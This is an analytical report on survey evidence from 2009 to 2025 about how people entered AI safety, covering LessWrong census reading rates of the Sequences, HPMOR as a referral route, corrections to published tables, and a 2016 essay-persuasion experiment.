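# How people came to AI safety and what they had read: the survey evidence, 2009 to 2025

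## What would a survey have to ask to show how people came to AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that may come to outperform people at most tasks while pursuing goals nobody meant to give them. The field was small for years, and many of its recruits came from two overlapping communities: readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about how to think well, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time. Surveys of LessWrong readers since 2009 and effective altruists since 2014, along with a handful of smaller surveys of people already working on AI risk, provide most of the evidence on how people found the field and what they had read by then.

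### The essays and the communities around them

The Sequences are essays on rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published between 2006 and 2009. A 2015 ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, collects most of them and adds other posts from the same years. Two people who say they have read the Sequences may therefore have read somewhat different texts.

Most of the essays are about reasoning in general, such as what counts as evidence, how to change one's mind, and why people fool themselves. A smaller share are about AI. These argue roughly that intelligence and good intentions are separate, so a very capable machine would pursue whatever goal its makers specified, which might not be the one they intended. One essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", imagines a device that grants wishes literally. Its owner wishes for their mother to be far from the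 centre of a burning building, and the device moves her by making the building explode. Yudkowsky argues that human values have so many parts that a goal missing a few of them could go wrong in much the same way.

Yudkowsky also had recruitment in mind. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, he started a mailing list called SL4 around 2001 and grew frustrated with how badly people on it reasoned. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and then turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed the research required, partly to find and train new researchers. So it is fair to ask whether the essays helped do that.

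Yudkowsky's posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he launched with the economist Robin Hanson in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, he founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. He then wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific method to magic. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first chapter to 28 February 2010 and its last to 14 March 2015. The novel is not about AI, but it led many readers to LessWrong. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes a steady decline in the site's activity in 2015 and 2016, and a relaunch by a new team in 2017.

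Effective altruism took its name in 2011, when LessWrong was two years old, and *EA Survey 2017 Series* describes LessWrong as a "wellspring" of new members for several years. These dates matter for reading any of the surveys, because what people found depended on when they got interested. Someone who got interested in 2008 could read a blog with new posts almost daily, while someone who got interested in 2016 found a finished book, a finished novel, a forum that had lost many of its users and a movement with its own introductory material.

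### Whom the surveys reach

An entrant here is someone who has begun to work, study or seriously train in AI safety, not just read about it. No list of all entrants exists, so each survey reaches some other group that only partly overlaps with them.

The LessWrong census is a roughly annual online questionnaire for readers of the site. The blogger Scott Alexander started it, and other volunteers have since taken it over, as *The LessWrong Community Census* records. Anyone who sees the link can answer, and the call for the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) welcomed people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". Some respondents are surely entrants to AI safety, but it is hard to say how many. When Skyler ran the census in 2023, 82 people, or 15.6% of those who answered the question, gave AI as their field of work or study. That option covers both safety researchers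 and engineers who build recommendation systems. An AI safety researcher who has never visited LessWrong is also very unlikely to take the census.

This makes it easy to confuse the share of LessWrong readers who went into AI safety with the share of people in AI safety who had read LessWrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LessWrong has 10,000 readers and 200 of them go into AI safety. That is only 2% of readers, but if the whole field has 400 people, it is half the field. The census describes the 10,000 readers, while the question of how people came to AI safety is about the 400 people in the field.

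The EA Survey is aimed at a broader group. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, invites anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely". Many such people give to global health charities or work on animal welfare and have no plans to work on AI. Others are entrants, and a good number also read LessWrong. In Skyler's LessWrong census, 28.2% called themselves effective altruists and another 34.7% chose "sorta". The two surveys therefore partly draw on the same people, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

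Surveys of people who work or train in AI safety come closest to the right population, but they are small. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, ran the most detailed one in 2020. Its staff and advisers invited 242 people whose careers they considered promising, and 217 took part. This group is broader than AI safety, since the advisers also put forward people in biosecurity, community-building, and other fields. It is also narrower, because invitees had to know effective altruist ideas well enough, or have close enough ties to someone in the community, not to find the questions odd. Open Philanthropy found them much more engaged in the movement than the EA Survey's respondents. A machine learning researcher who took up safety after reading conference papers, and knew nobody in these circles, would probably not have been invited.

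Other surveys of this type covered different subjects. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop collected answers from about 125 researchers on their demographics, personalities and opinions. A comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentions a survey of 70 people on which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them. That is closer to the subject, but knowing which argument persuaded someone doesn't show whether they came across it in an essay, a book or a conversation.

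### Four measures that are easy to confuse

"She came in through the Sequences" could mean at least four things: that she read them, that she first heard of AI safety through them, that she credits them with influencing what she did later, or that she read them before anything else on the subject. People often confuse these meanings and cite a figure for one as evidence for another.

An invented respondent, Ingrid, hears from a friend that she would enjoy HPMOR. She reads it, follows it to LessWrong and reads about half of the Sequences. Some time later she reads a book on the dangers of advanced AI, then takes a course on AI safety and starts applying for research jobs.

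The 2023 census has an option that fits Ingrid exactly, "About 50% of the Sequences". An analyst would count her as a reader if the tally includes everyone who has read some of them, but not if it includes only those who have read "all or nearly all". Her answer also doesn't show which half she read, so she could have missed nearly everything in them about AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Overcoming Bias*, a guide to his posts on the blog, called the material heavily interdependent and suggested reading it in chronological order, but many people must have followed links instead.

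Her answer about where she first heard of the subject depends on which subject the question names. The census question is about how she found LessWrong, and it offers both HPMOR and "a friend", which are both true, but she can give only one. The EA Survey's question is about effective altruism, which she may not have come across until the course. If she came across it between reading HPMOR and finding LessWrong, her answer would probably be counted under LessWrong, because the 2020 edition had no separate category for the novel. She might answer "the Sequences" only if the question were about AI safety itself and the half she read included the relevant essays.

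Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey described in their own words how they had first met effective altruist or "adjacent" ideas, a label that included rationality and existential risk, and a staff member sorted the answers. If a friend had merely mentioned HPMOR and the respondent had gone on to read it, the coder credited HPMOR, and credited the friend only for playing a central part. The coder separately noted whether another person had been involved in any way, which was true for 79 of the 217 respondents, or 36%. That is about ten percentage points more than the share tagged "personal contact" under the stricter rule. The coder admitted in a footnote that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent", which seems too harsh. Both figures describe the same respondents, so the gap shows how much a first-contact figure can depend on the coding.

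A question about influence might get a different answer again. Ingrid might well say that the course mattered most, since it led to the job applications, and that the book persuaded her the problem was real. If she can tick as many boxes as she likes, she may add LessWrong and her friend. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that in an early EA Survey, 126 respondents had first heard of effective altruism from friends, while 237 said that personal contact had been important in getting them into it. Apparently, many people had first heard of effective altruism before they had the personal contact that mattered to them.

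The form of the question also affects the answer. Open Philanthropy first asked people to think back over their lives since the age of eleven and choose the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Ingrid could easily choose her friend, a university supervisor, the book and the course, and leave out the essays. Later in the same questionnaire, people rated 34 named influences one by one, including Yudkowsky's works, which she would probably mark as having helped. Both answers would be honest, because a list prompts people to report moderate effects that they wouldn't think to mention when recalling only the few things they remember most strongly.

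She read HPMOR before the essays, so the essays came first only if fiction doesn't count. If only writing about AI counts, the answer again depends on which half of the Sequences she read.

So Ingrid read only some of the essays, came to AI safety through a novel or a friend, and was influenced most by a course. Someone who thinks the Sequences built the field could cite her as evidence, and so could someone who thinks courses have replaced the Sequences.

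### Which measures the surveys contain

| Survey | Had read the essays | First heard | Influence | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, as run by Skyler in 2023 | Yes, as a rough fraction | Of LessWrong | No | No |
| EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities | No | Of effective altruism | Yes, on getting involved in effective altruism | No |
| Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey | Only indirectly, through the ratings of Yudkowsky's works | Of effective altruist and adjacent ideas | Yes, on the good a person expects to do | In part, where respondents happened to tell it |

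The column for first contact has no entry for AI safety, though at least one small survey included a question about it. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, which sought about a hundred responses, asked when people were first exposed to the topic. One reader gave up on the form, writing, "I have no clue when I first heard about AI safety." This person had absorbed the idea gradually and said there was no day on which it was new. That is probably common among people who spent years on LessWrong, where AI came up during discussions of other things. If so, a first-contact question works worst for the readers who know the essays best.

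No published survey appears to have recorded the full order in which entrants read things, although training programmes may have similar information in their application forms. The nearest substitute is Open Philanthropy's survey, which asked respondents for an "origin story" of one or two paragraphs on how they had come to this work. Many of those stories must contain a sequence of books, sites and people, but the published analysis only categorises how each one began. About 15% of respondents needed more than one tag, either because they could not say which of several sources came first or because they had met several at around the same time. Interviews preserve more of the sequence. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* traces the paths of eleven people, but it warns that they are not a random sample, and eleven is too few to estimate percentages.

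A survey that could settle how people came to AI safety would sample people who had entered the field by any route. They would list what they had read, watched and attended, in order and with rough dates, and mark where AI risk first came up and what changed their plans. The survey would also ask what would have happened without those influences, since a person who read the Sequences in 2012 might otherwise have reached the same job through a book in 2015. Open Philanthropy asked this about the factors people ranked highest. Finally, the survey would have to reach people soon after they entered the field. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first encountered these ideas in 2015 or earlier, so by 2020 that half were describing events at least five years old.

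## How many LessWrong readers had read the Sequences, and how had they found the site?

In most years, a little over half of the people who took the LessWrong census had read at least half of the Sequences. Between 23% and 40% had read all or nearly all of them, and the highest values come from small surveys. In every census since 2012 that reported a figure, more than a fifth of respondents had found the site through HPMOR. The share who had been around since Overcoming Bias fell from over a quarter in 2011 to 8% in 2024.

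| Census | Respondents | Read all or nearly all | Read half or more | Came through HPMOR | There since Overcoming Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 253 (23.2%) | 589 (54.0%) | 196 (18.0%) | 302 (27.7%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 306 (25.8%) | 673 (56.8%) | 262 (22.1%) | 265 (22.4%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 419 (25.6%) | 915 (55.9%) | 400 (24.4%) | 285 (17.4%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 427 (28.4%) | 878 (58.4%) | 385 (25.6%) | 210 (14.0%) |
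| 2016 | 3,083 | 487 (23.3%) | 1,068 (51.2%) | 542 (26.4%) | 171 (8.3%) |
| 2017 | about 300 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 61 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | 73 (39.7%) | 127 (69.0%) | 51 (28.8%) | 18 (10.2%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 211 (38.2%) | 328 (59.4%) | 149 (28.5%) | 41 (7.8%) |
| 2024 | 279 | – | – | 57 (21.9%) | 20 (7.7%) |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The 2025 census stayed open into January 2026.

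"Half or more" combines the answers "about 50%", "about 75%", and "all or nearly all". In 2011, 589 of 1,090 people (169 + 167 + 253, or 54.0%) gave one of these answers. In 2014, 878 of 1,503 did (209 + 242 + 427, or 58.4%).

The percentages for 2011 to 2014 are shares of everyone in the published results, because those results don't always show how many people skipped a question. From 2016 on, they are shares of the people who answered. Leaving out the 8 people missing from the reading question in 2011 and the 26 missing in 2014 would raise the reading figures by about a point at most. In 2016 the choice of whom to count matters a great deal, because almost a third of respondents gave no answer.

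### Errors in the published tables

Three of the early tables contain mistakes that could mislead anyone who copies the percentages without checking them against the counts.

*2011 Survey Results* reports that 234 people, or 32.5%, had taken only "a quick glance" at the Sequences. The percentage is a misprint, since 234 out of 1,090 is 21.5%, and the printed figure would make the answers to the question add up to about 110%. Together with the 89 people who had never looked at the Sequences, this group made up 30% of respondents, not the 41% implied by the printed figure.

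The 2012 table lists 306 people, or 24.9%, as having read all of the Sequences, but the count and the percentage don't match. The published tables for that year cover 1,185 people, ten fewer than the official total, and 306 is 25.8% of 1,185. The count is probably correct, because with 306 in that row, the answers and blanks add up to 1,183, two short of 1,185. If 24.9% were correct, the row would hold about 295 people and the total would be 13 short.

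The 2013 table is missing more people. Its rows, including 24 blanks, add up to 1,306, but 1,636 people took the census, so 330 (20.2%) are missing. The table also has no row for people who had read some of the Sequences but less than a quarter, an answer that 19.2% chose in 2012 and 18.0% in 2014. Somebody almost certainly lost that row while preparing the results. The other counts are still usable if divided by 1,636. Dividing by only the people listed as having answered would raise the share who had read everything from 26% to 33%, and the share who had read half or more from 56% to 71%.

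### The estimate from 2009

Scott Alexander ran the first survey when LessWrong was about two months old. He asked how much of Overcoming Bias people had read and let them answer in their own words. Many gave answers like "Oh, most of it", so he converted them to numbers, counting "most" as 75% and "a bit" as 25%. He concluded in *Survey Results* that the average respondent had read about half of the blog, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Robin Hanson's.

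This figure is an average, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the "half or more" column. The average would be half if everyone had read half, or if half the people had read everything and the rest nothing. The question also covered the whole blog, including Hanson's posts on economics and other subjects, while the later censuses asked only about the Sequences.

The estimate does suggest that early readers had read a lot. Respondents had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community, so the typical respondent arrived in the spring of 2008, while Yudkowsky was still writing the essays. Many must have read them as they came out, and probably didn't think of them as a single work they could finish.

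### Reading from 2011 to 2014

The four censuses from 2011 to 2014 are the best part of the series. Alexander ran all of them, each drew more than a thousand people, and the answers from "about 50%" upward stayed essentially the same. (The lower end changed. In 2012 he replaced the "quick glance" with "less than 25%" and added an option for people who had never heard of the Sequences.)

Over these years the share who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23.2% to 28.4%, and the share who had read half or more rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. With random samples of this size, the first increase would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the second would be a little over two. The samples weren't random, though, and about half of the 2014 respondents had taken an earlier census, so some of the increase may come from the same people reading further.

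The time people had spent in the community suggests the same thing. The median respondent had been there for two years in 2012 and roughly three in 2014. In both 2009 and 2011, people who had been there longer had also read more. The rise could therefore reflect respondents' longer time in the community, even if newcomers were reading only as much as earlier newcomers had.

Not all long-time members had read the Sequences in full, either. In 2011, 302 respondents had been present since Overcoming Bias, but only 253 respondents in total had read almost all of the Sequences, so at least 49 of the 302 had not.

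At the other extreme, 99 respondents to the 2012 LessWrong census (8.4%) didn't know what the Sequences were. In the results, Alexander explained to them that Yudkowsky had written these essays and urged them to start reading. In *2014 Survey Results*, 106 people gave the same answer, another 42 knew of the essays but had never looked at them, and 270 had read less than a quarter. These 418 people, 28% of respondents, had read little or none of the site's founding texts.

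Somewhat more than half of the people who took the LessWrong census in 2014 had read at least half of the Sequences, and under 30% had read nearly all of them. These figures help in judging how much of the Sequences people who came to AI safety through LessWrong are likely to have read.

People who had read most of the Sequences and liked them may have valued them for reasons that had little to do with AI. In 2014 Alexander collected people's favourite LessWrong posts, and ten received at least five votes. "An Alien God", Yudkowsky's essay on evolution as a designer without a mind, came first with eleven. Most of the others deal with belief, politics or habits of thought, and three are by Alexander. Only "That Alien Message", with six votes, is plainly about what a much faster intelligence could do. Skyler, who has run the census since 2022, asked that year for the most important lesson people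 had learned. The two most common answers, with eight votes each, were essays on how beliefs should depend on evidence, and no lesson named by more than one person was about AI. But asking for a "lesson" invites that kind of answer, and the vote counts are tiny.

### How people found the site

In 2011 the largest group of respondents, 302 people, had been there since Overcoming Bias. Links from other blogs had brought 259, HPMOR 196, friends 121 and search engines 96. Only one person had come through a class at school, and only one chose that option in 2013, so formal teaching brought few people to LessWrong in those years.

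By 2014 the Overcoming Bias group had halved as a share of respondents, from 27.7% to 14.0%, but the number of people in it had fallen by less than a third, from 302 to 210. If all 302 had still been answering, they would have made up 20.1% of the 2014 respondents. So a bit more than half of the fall in share came from other people joining, and the rest from veterans who left or no longer took the census.

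Veterans could not have come through HPMOR, a novel that Yudkowsky began in 2010, so as they became a smaller part of the sample, the share for every other route rose. Without veterans, the share who came through HPMOR was 24.9% in 2011 (196 of 788) and 29.8% in 2014 (385 of 1,293). That is an increase of about five points, compared with nearly eight in the published percentages. Most of it had happened by 2012, when the share was 28.5%.

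Even so, this is a remarkable result for fan fiction. Only 17 people (1.1%) in 2014 and 14 in 2016 had come through any other story. Skyler, who also came to LessWrong through HPMOR, wondered whether the novel's author's notes had sent readers to the site, but found the link in only one or two of them. Yudkowsky published the novel under the pen name "Less Wrong", which may have helped. It was also prominent enough among Harry Potter fans to reach people who would never have looked at an economist's blog. Alexander found a slight sign of a different audience in 2012, when women made up 14% of those who had come through HPMOR and about 10% of all respondents, but he thought the difference was minor.

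In 2014, 1,121 respondents had read at least part of HPMOR, including 897 who had read all the chapters then available. About a third as many, 385, named the novel as their route to LessWrong. The rest presumably knew the site first or credited whoever had pointed them to it. More than twice as many respondents had finished the available chapters as had read nearly all of the Sequences, the essays the novel was meant to lead people to.

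Links from other websites, taken together, brought more people to LessWrong than HPMOR did in 2011, 2012 and 2014 (464 against 385 in 2014). HPMOR was still the largest single source, because the links came from so many places. Skyler's description of HPMOR as basically always the largest source of referrals therefore holds for those years only if the linking sites are counted separately. Of the 134 people who named the blog that had sent them in 2011, 18 named Common Sense Atheism, the most common answer. Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, accounted for 11, and most blogs for one or two.

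By 2014 the blog that readers most often said had led them to the site was Alexander's own, Slate Star Codex, with 40 mentions.

### What changed after 2014

There was no census in 2015. In 2016 a reader who had been doing market research for a new website took over the survey and aimed it at people who had left LessWrong as well as those who had stayed. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 3,083 respondents between 24 March and 1 May, about twice as many as in 2014.

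These respondents were a different group. When the organiser asked which communities they were active in, 353 chose LessWrong and 832 chose Slate Star Codex. Of those who answered a question about commenting, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong in the past year. More than half had never registered an account, compared with 35% in 2014.

The share who had read nearly all of the Sequences fell from 28.4% in 2014 to 23.3%, although the number of such people rose from 427 to 487. Keeping all the 2014 respondents and adding about 600 people, only one in ten of whom had read nearly everything, would give about the same result. Nobody knows how many people answered both times, so this is only a hypothetical calculation, but it shows that the percentage could drop without anyone reading less.

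The 2016 figure is even less reliable because only 2,086 of the 3,083 respondents answered the reading question. If none of the others had read nearly all of the essays, the share among all respondents would be 15.8%. That is probably too low, though people who no longer cared about LessWrong had the most reason to skip questions about it.

After that the series nearly ended. The 2017 survey drew about 300 responses. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reported 61 respondents to a survey run by a single user. The moderators had not put it on the front page, and one almost daily reader wrote that they had missed it. A member of the LessWrong team explained that this was not the official survey. The team had planned a larger one for around April but changed its priorities because of the pandemic.

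Skyler revived the census in 2022 and got 186 responses. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 172 of them came in the first week and only two in each of the third and fourth weeks. For the 2023 census, Skyler asked podcasters and online groups to spread the word, which helped raise the number of responses to 558. About a quarter of respondents that year found the link somewhere other than LessWrong. In 2024, Skyler put less effort into publicity and the number fell to 279.

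By contrast, Alexander's separate survey for Slate Star Codex, and later for its successor Astral Codex Ten, grew from 649 respondents in 2014 to 8,077 in 2018, and had 7,341 in 2022. Everyone who subscribes to his blog gets the survey by email, so the comparison isn't quite fair to LessWrong, but the census was clearly no longer reaching many people with some interest in these ideas. Alexander's essays had also become standard reading among those who did take the census. In 2023, 49% had read at least half of "the Codex", a collection of his posts, compared with 59% for the Sequences.

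The answer options changed too. The referral question listed Slate Star Codex from 2016 on, while earlier respondents had to write it in. The 2016 list also offered both "been here since" the Overcoming Bias days, which 171 people chose, and "Overcoming Bias", which 80 chose. Adding the two raises the share from 8.3% to 12.2%, but it mixes people who took part in the old blog with people who came across it later.

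In 2022 Skyler added an answer to the reading question for people who had read all or nearly all of "the highlights", a shorter selection from the Sequences. Someone who had read the highlights and half of the Sequences had to choose between two true answers. Six people picked the highlights in 2022 and 27 did in 2023. If all 27 had read at least half of the Sequences, the 2023 share who had done so would rise from 59.4% to 64.3%. Most probably hadn't, since the highlights are much less than half, so the effect is likely to be smaller.

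### Which comparisons survive the break

The share of LessWrong census respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23.3% in 2016 to 39.7% in 2022, but their number fell from 427 in 2014 to 73 in 2022. Between 2014 and 2022, the number of respondents who had read half or more fell by 86%, and the number who had read less than half fell by about 90%. The higher share therefore doesn't show that LessWrong readers had become more studious.

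Skyler suspected as much, and guessed that fewer people had found the 2022 survey and that those who did were unusually keen on LessWrong. Respondents' occupations fit this explanation. In 2014, 42 people gave AI as their field, or 2.8% of the total. In 2022, 32 people did, or 18.0% of those who answered. AI had grown as a profession in the meantime, so part of the shift must be real. But the share of AI workers rose about sixfold, so the two groups are hardly the same population, and we can learn little about either by comparing their reading habits.

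Longer membership probably also contributed. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 had been in the community for five years, compared with about three in 2014, and so had had more time to read.

The reading figures are not reliable even from one recent year to the next. The share who had read half or more of the Sequences fell from 69.0% in 2022 to 59.4% in 2023, although the organiser and the question were the same. Reading habits don't change that fast, but the number of respondents tripled. Even a random sample as small as the one in 2022 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

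The referral figures appear more reliable. The share of respondents who came through a friend was 11.1% in 2011 and stayed between 11% and 15% in the seven later censuses with figures, despite three different organisers and samples of very different sizes. This gives some confidence in the figures, since there is no obvious reason for the true share to have changed much. The share who came through search engines varied more, from 6.4% in 2016 to 16.4% in 2022 and 7.5% in 2023, but the 2022 figure looks like an accident of that year's small sample.

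If we again leave out the people who had been there since Overcoming Bias, HPMOR's share was steady, at 29.8% in 2014, 28.8% in 2016, 32.1% in 2022 and 30.9% in 2023. It fell to 23.8% in 2024, but that figure rests on 57 people, so the drop may be noise. Over more than a decade, roughly a quarter to a third of the respondents who arrived after the Overcoming Bias days had come through the novel.

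That describes everyone who was still answering, including people who had arrived many years before. In 2023, Skyler separated newer readers from older ones within a single census to see how new readers were finding the site, which also avoided comparing different samples. Removing anyone with more than five years in the community left 302 people, of whom 65 (21.5%) had come through HPMOR. Subtracting them from the total leaves 84 of 221 (38%) among the longer-standing members.

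So the novel mattered less to newer readers, though perhaps by less than those two figures suggest. The 2023 figure for the older group overstates how many people the novel originally brought. With the Overcoming Bias veterans also removed, HPMOR accounts for about 46% of that group, but it accounted for just under 30% in 2014 and 2016, when most of this generation was arriving or had recently arrived. People who came through HPMOR seem to have stayed longer than others, or to have been more willing to fill in a census years later. Some respondents may also have named HPMOR because they had forgotten a less memorable link or conversation.

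Memory is a problem for the newer group as well. Four of the 302 said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, which ended when LessWrong opened fourteen years earlier. Skyler thought they might have meant that they found the site through a recommendation on Overcoming Bias.

In 2024 Skyler looked at an even newer group, people who had been in the community for a year or less. Eight of the 42 had come through HPMOR, and nine through Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten. These numbers are too small to rank the sources, but HPMOR was still bringing people in almost ten years after Yudkowsky finished the novel.

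In the 2023 survey, 21 people had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site, and 20 of them had been in the community for five years or less. Those 20 were only 6.6% of this newer group, about a third as many as had come through HPMOR.

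## Did people who had read more of the essays worry more about AI?

They probably did, though the link looks modest. In 2011, the LessWrong members with the closest ties to the site, who had generally read more of the Sequences, named AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe more often than other members did. In a 2016 experiment, reading a single essay about AI risk made people slightly more concerned. However, most of the people in these surveys who feared AI worked on something else.

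### How many respondents feared AI most

From 2011 to 2014, people who took the LessWrong census chose which disaster they feared most. The 2012 question was which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Between 13.5% and 16.5% chose "unfriendly AI", LessWrong's name for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Engineered pandemics were the most common answer every year, and environmental collapse also ranked above AI in 2012 and 2013.

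| Census | Named unfriendly AI | Named an engineered pandemic | Average chance given of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe | Worked or studied in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | – | 73.1% | – |
| 2011 | 180 (16.5%) | 194 (17.8%) | 67.6% | 43 (3.9%) |
| 2012 | 160 (13.5%) | 272 (23.0%) | 71.1% | 39 (3.3%) |
| 2013 | 233 (14.2%) | 374 (22.8%) | 72.9% | 47 (2.9%) |
| 2014 | 244 (16.2%) | 310 (20.6%) | 72.1% | 42 (2.8%) |
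| 2023 | – | – | 57.6% | 82 (15.6%) |

These shares understate how many people worried about AI, because each respondent could pick only one disaster, and it had to happen by 2100. The median guess for the year of the Singularity, the point at which machines would far surpass people, was 2080 in the 2011 survey and 2090 in the 2014 survey. A quarter of those who answered in 2014 put it at 2150 or later, so they had little reason to expect AI to kill anyone by 2100.

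People also didn't necessarily think they should work on the disaster they considered most likely. In the comments on *2014 Survey Results*, one reader pointed out that pandemics kept ranking first and that the community had done almost nothing about them. Another replied that a typical member could probably do little about pandemics and should choose risks that fewer people were working on.

The published totals do limit how far reading the Sequences can have led people to put AI first. In 2014, 427 respondents had read nearly all of them, but only 244 people across the whole survey put AI first. Even if all 244 were among the 427, the other 183 (43%) must have named something else or skipped the question. The same calculation gives a minimum of 29% in 2011, 48% in 2012 and 44% in 2013.

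Respondents were more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2014. The median chance they gave of getting to 2100 without a catastrophe fell from 80% to 65%. AI may well be the main reason, since the median guess for the Singularity had moved earlier, to 2040, but the question covers every kind of catastrophe and the 2023 results don't rank them.

### The 2011 index

The most direct test of whether closer readers worried more is in a comment under *2011 Survey Results*. The commenter averaged three measures of how strongly each person was tied to LessWrong, after putting them on a common scale: how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, and their karma, the score their posts and comments received from other users' votes.

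The analysis covered 822 people who had answered at least one of the probability questions in percentages. Those with a higher score more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and expected the Singularity sooner. The reader counted only differences that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but didn't say how large they were.

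An average like this can't show what reading contributed. Its covariance with concern about AI is the average of the covariances for reading, time and karma, so it can be positive even if reading has no connection with concern. Karma is especially problematic because members award it to each other, so someone who shares the prevailing view of AI may find it easier to earn. Also, only 684 of the 1,090 respondents gave a karma figure, so at least 138 of the 822 lacked one.

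Reading alone was probably associated with concern about AI, since the reader merged the three measures only after finding that they showed similar patterns. The results on AI also held up in a further check that left out time in the community, so long membership is unlikely to explain everything, but the combined measure still included karma. To isolate reading, someone would have to compare people with the same karma and time in the community who had read different amounts. Alexander published most of the individual answers, so this is possible, but nobody appears to have done it for concern about AI.

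The 2009 survey doesn't show that people who had read more of the essays worried more about AI. *Survey Results* reports that people who had read more and been around longer were more likely to believe in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Alexander listed no similar correlation for the question about catastrophe. But the survey had only 166 respondents and that question didn't mention AI, so he could easily have missed a link.

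### The "weird" correlation in 2014

Respondents to the 2014 census rated the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety research organisation, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.9, so many people who named another disaster must still have approved of work on AI risk.

Support for MIRI's mission correlated with belief in many worlds (0.26), belief in cryonics (0.22) and the belief that people now alive might live to 1,000 (0.29). Alexander saw an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor" in this pattern and asked someone better at statistics to run a proper factor analysis.

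People could agree with the Sequences without having read them, since they could have picked up these beliefs elsewhere, and the published correlations don't include the question about reading them. Two years earlier, Alexander had called a similar group of beliefs the "scifi cluster", which suggests science fiction as one possible source.

He called it weird that support for MIRI's mission had a correlation of −0.174 with the variable "P Global Catastrophic Risk", which seemed to mean that people who backed work on AI risk thought a catastrophe less likely. But the label is misleading. The 2009 and 2011 results described the question as the chance that humanity reaches 2100 *without* a catastrophe, and the average answers were 73.1% and 67.6%. The 2014 average was 72.1%. If that were the chance of a catastrophe, LessWrong readers would have become much more pessimistic in three years without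 anyone noticing. When Skyler used the same heading in 2023, the question below it still asked about avoiding catastrophe, and respondents complained about the mismatch.

So the negative correlation is what one would expect. People who supported MIRI's mission gave humanity a lower chance of getting through the century, as did people who donated more to MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). But the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.174 means one answer accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Some respondents may have answered the heading instead of the question, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

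### Three ways to explain the link

The obvious explanation is that the Sequences persuaded people. Alexander explained the 2009 results on many worlds and cryonics this way, and suggested that newcomers who doubted either idea go back and read the posts about it.

The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already worries about AI has more reason to read hundreds of essays by a person who shares that worry.

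Alternatively, people who found the arguments unconvincing may have left. Suppose 20 of 100 new readers fear AI and nobody changes their mind. If half of the other 80 leave, the share who fear AI rises from 20% to 33%. Those who remain will also have had more time to read than new readers.

Enough people left or stopped answering for this to matter. Alexander estimated that about 500 of the 2012 respondents had taken the 2011 census, so more than half of the 1,090 people who answered in 2011 did not answer in 2012. Turnover was highest among people who only read the site. About a quarter of them had also answered the year before, compared with about three quarters of those who had written for its main section. Nobody asked the people who dropped out why they did, so their reasons may have had nothing to do with AI.

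The yearly totals don't help to choose between these explanations. The share of people who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose by about five percentage points from 2011 to 2014, while the share naming AI hardly changed. But even if reading that much doubled a person's chance of naming AI from 14% to 28%, a five-point rise in such readers would raise the share naming AI by only 0.7 points, too little to notice in surveys of this size.

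### An experiment with assigned reading

In September 2016 Alexander ran an experiment that could distinguish persuasion from the other two explanations. His call for volunteers, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and answer questions. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid.

Each participant got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, including a draft of Alexander's own essay and a long post from the blog Wait But Why. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, asked whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI, so the groups should have been similar before reading. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of participants were fairly sure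 who had written their essay.

He reported the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays had about the same effect, and their readers ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. All five groups averaged between 5 and 6 after reading, so the essays can't have added a full point. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

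One commenter suspected that people were just being polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had asked what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they hadn't realised they were the comparison group. But people who received a persuasive essay could still have wanted to please him. A similar worry came up in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents may have given higher estimates because they knew the survey's author thought the risk was high.

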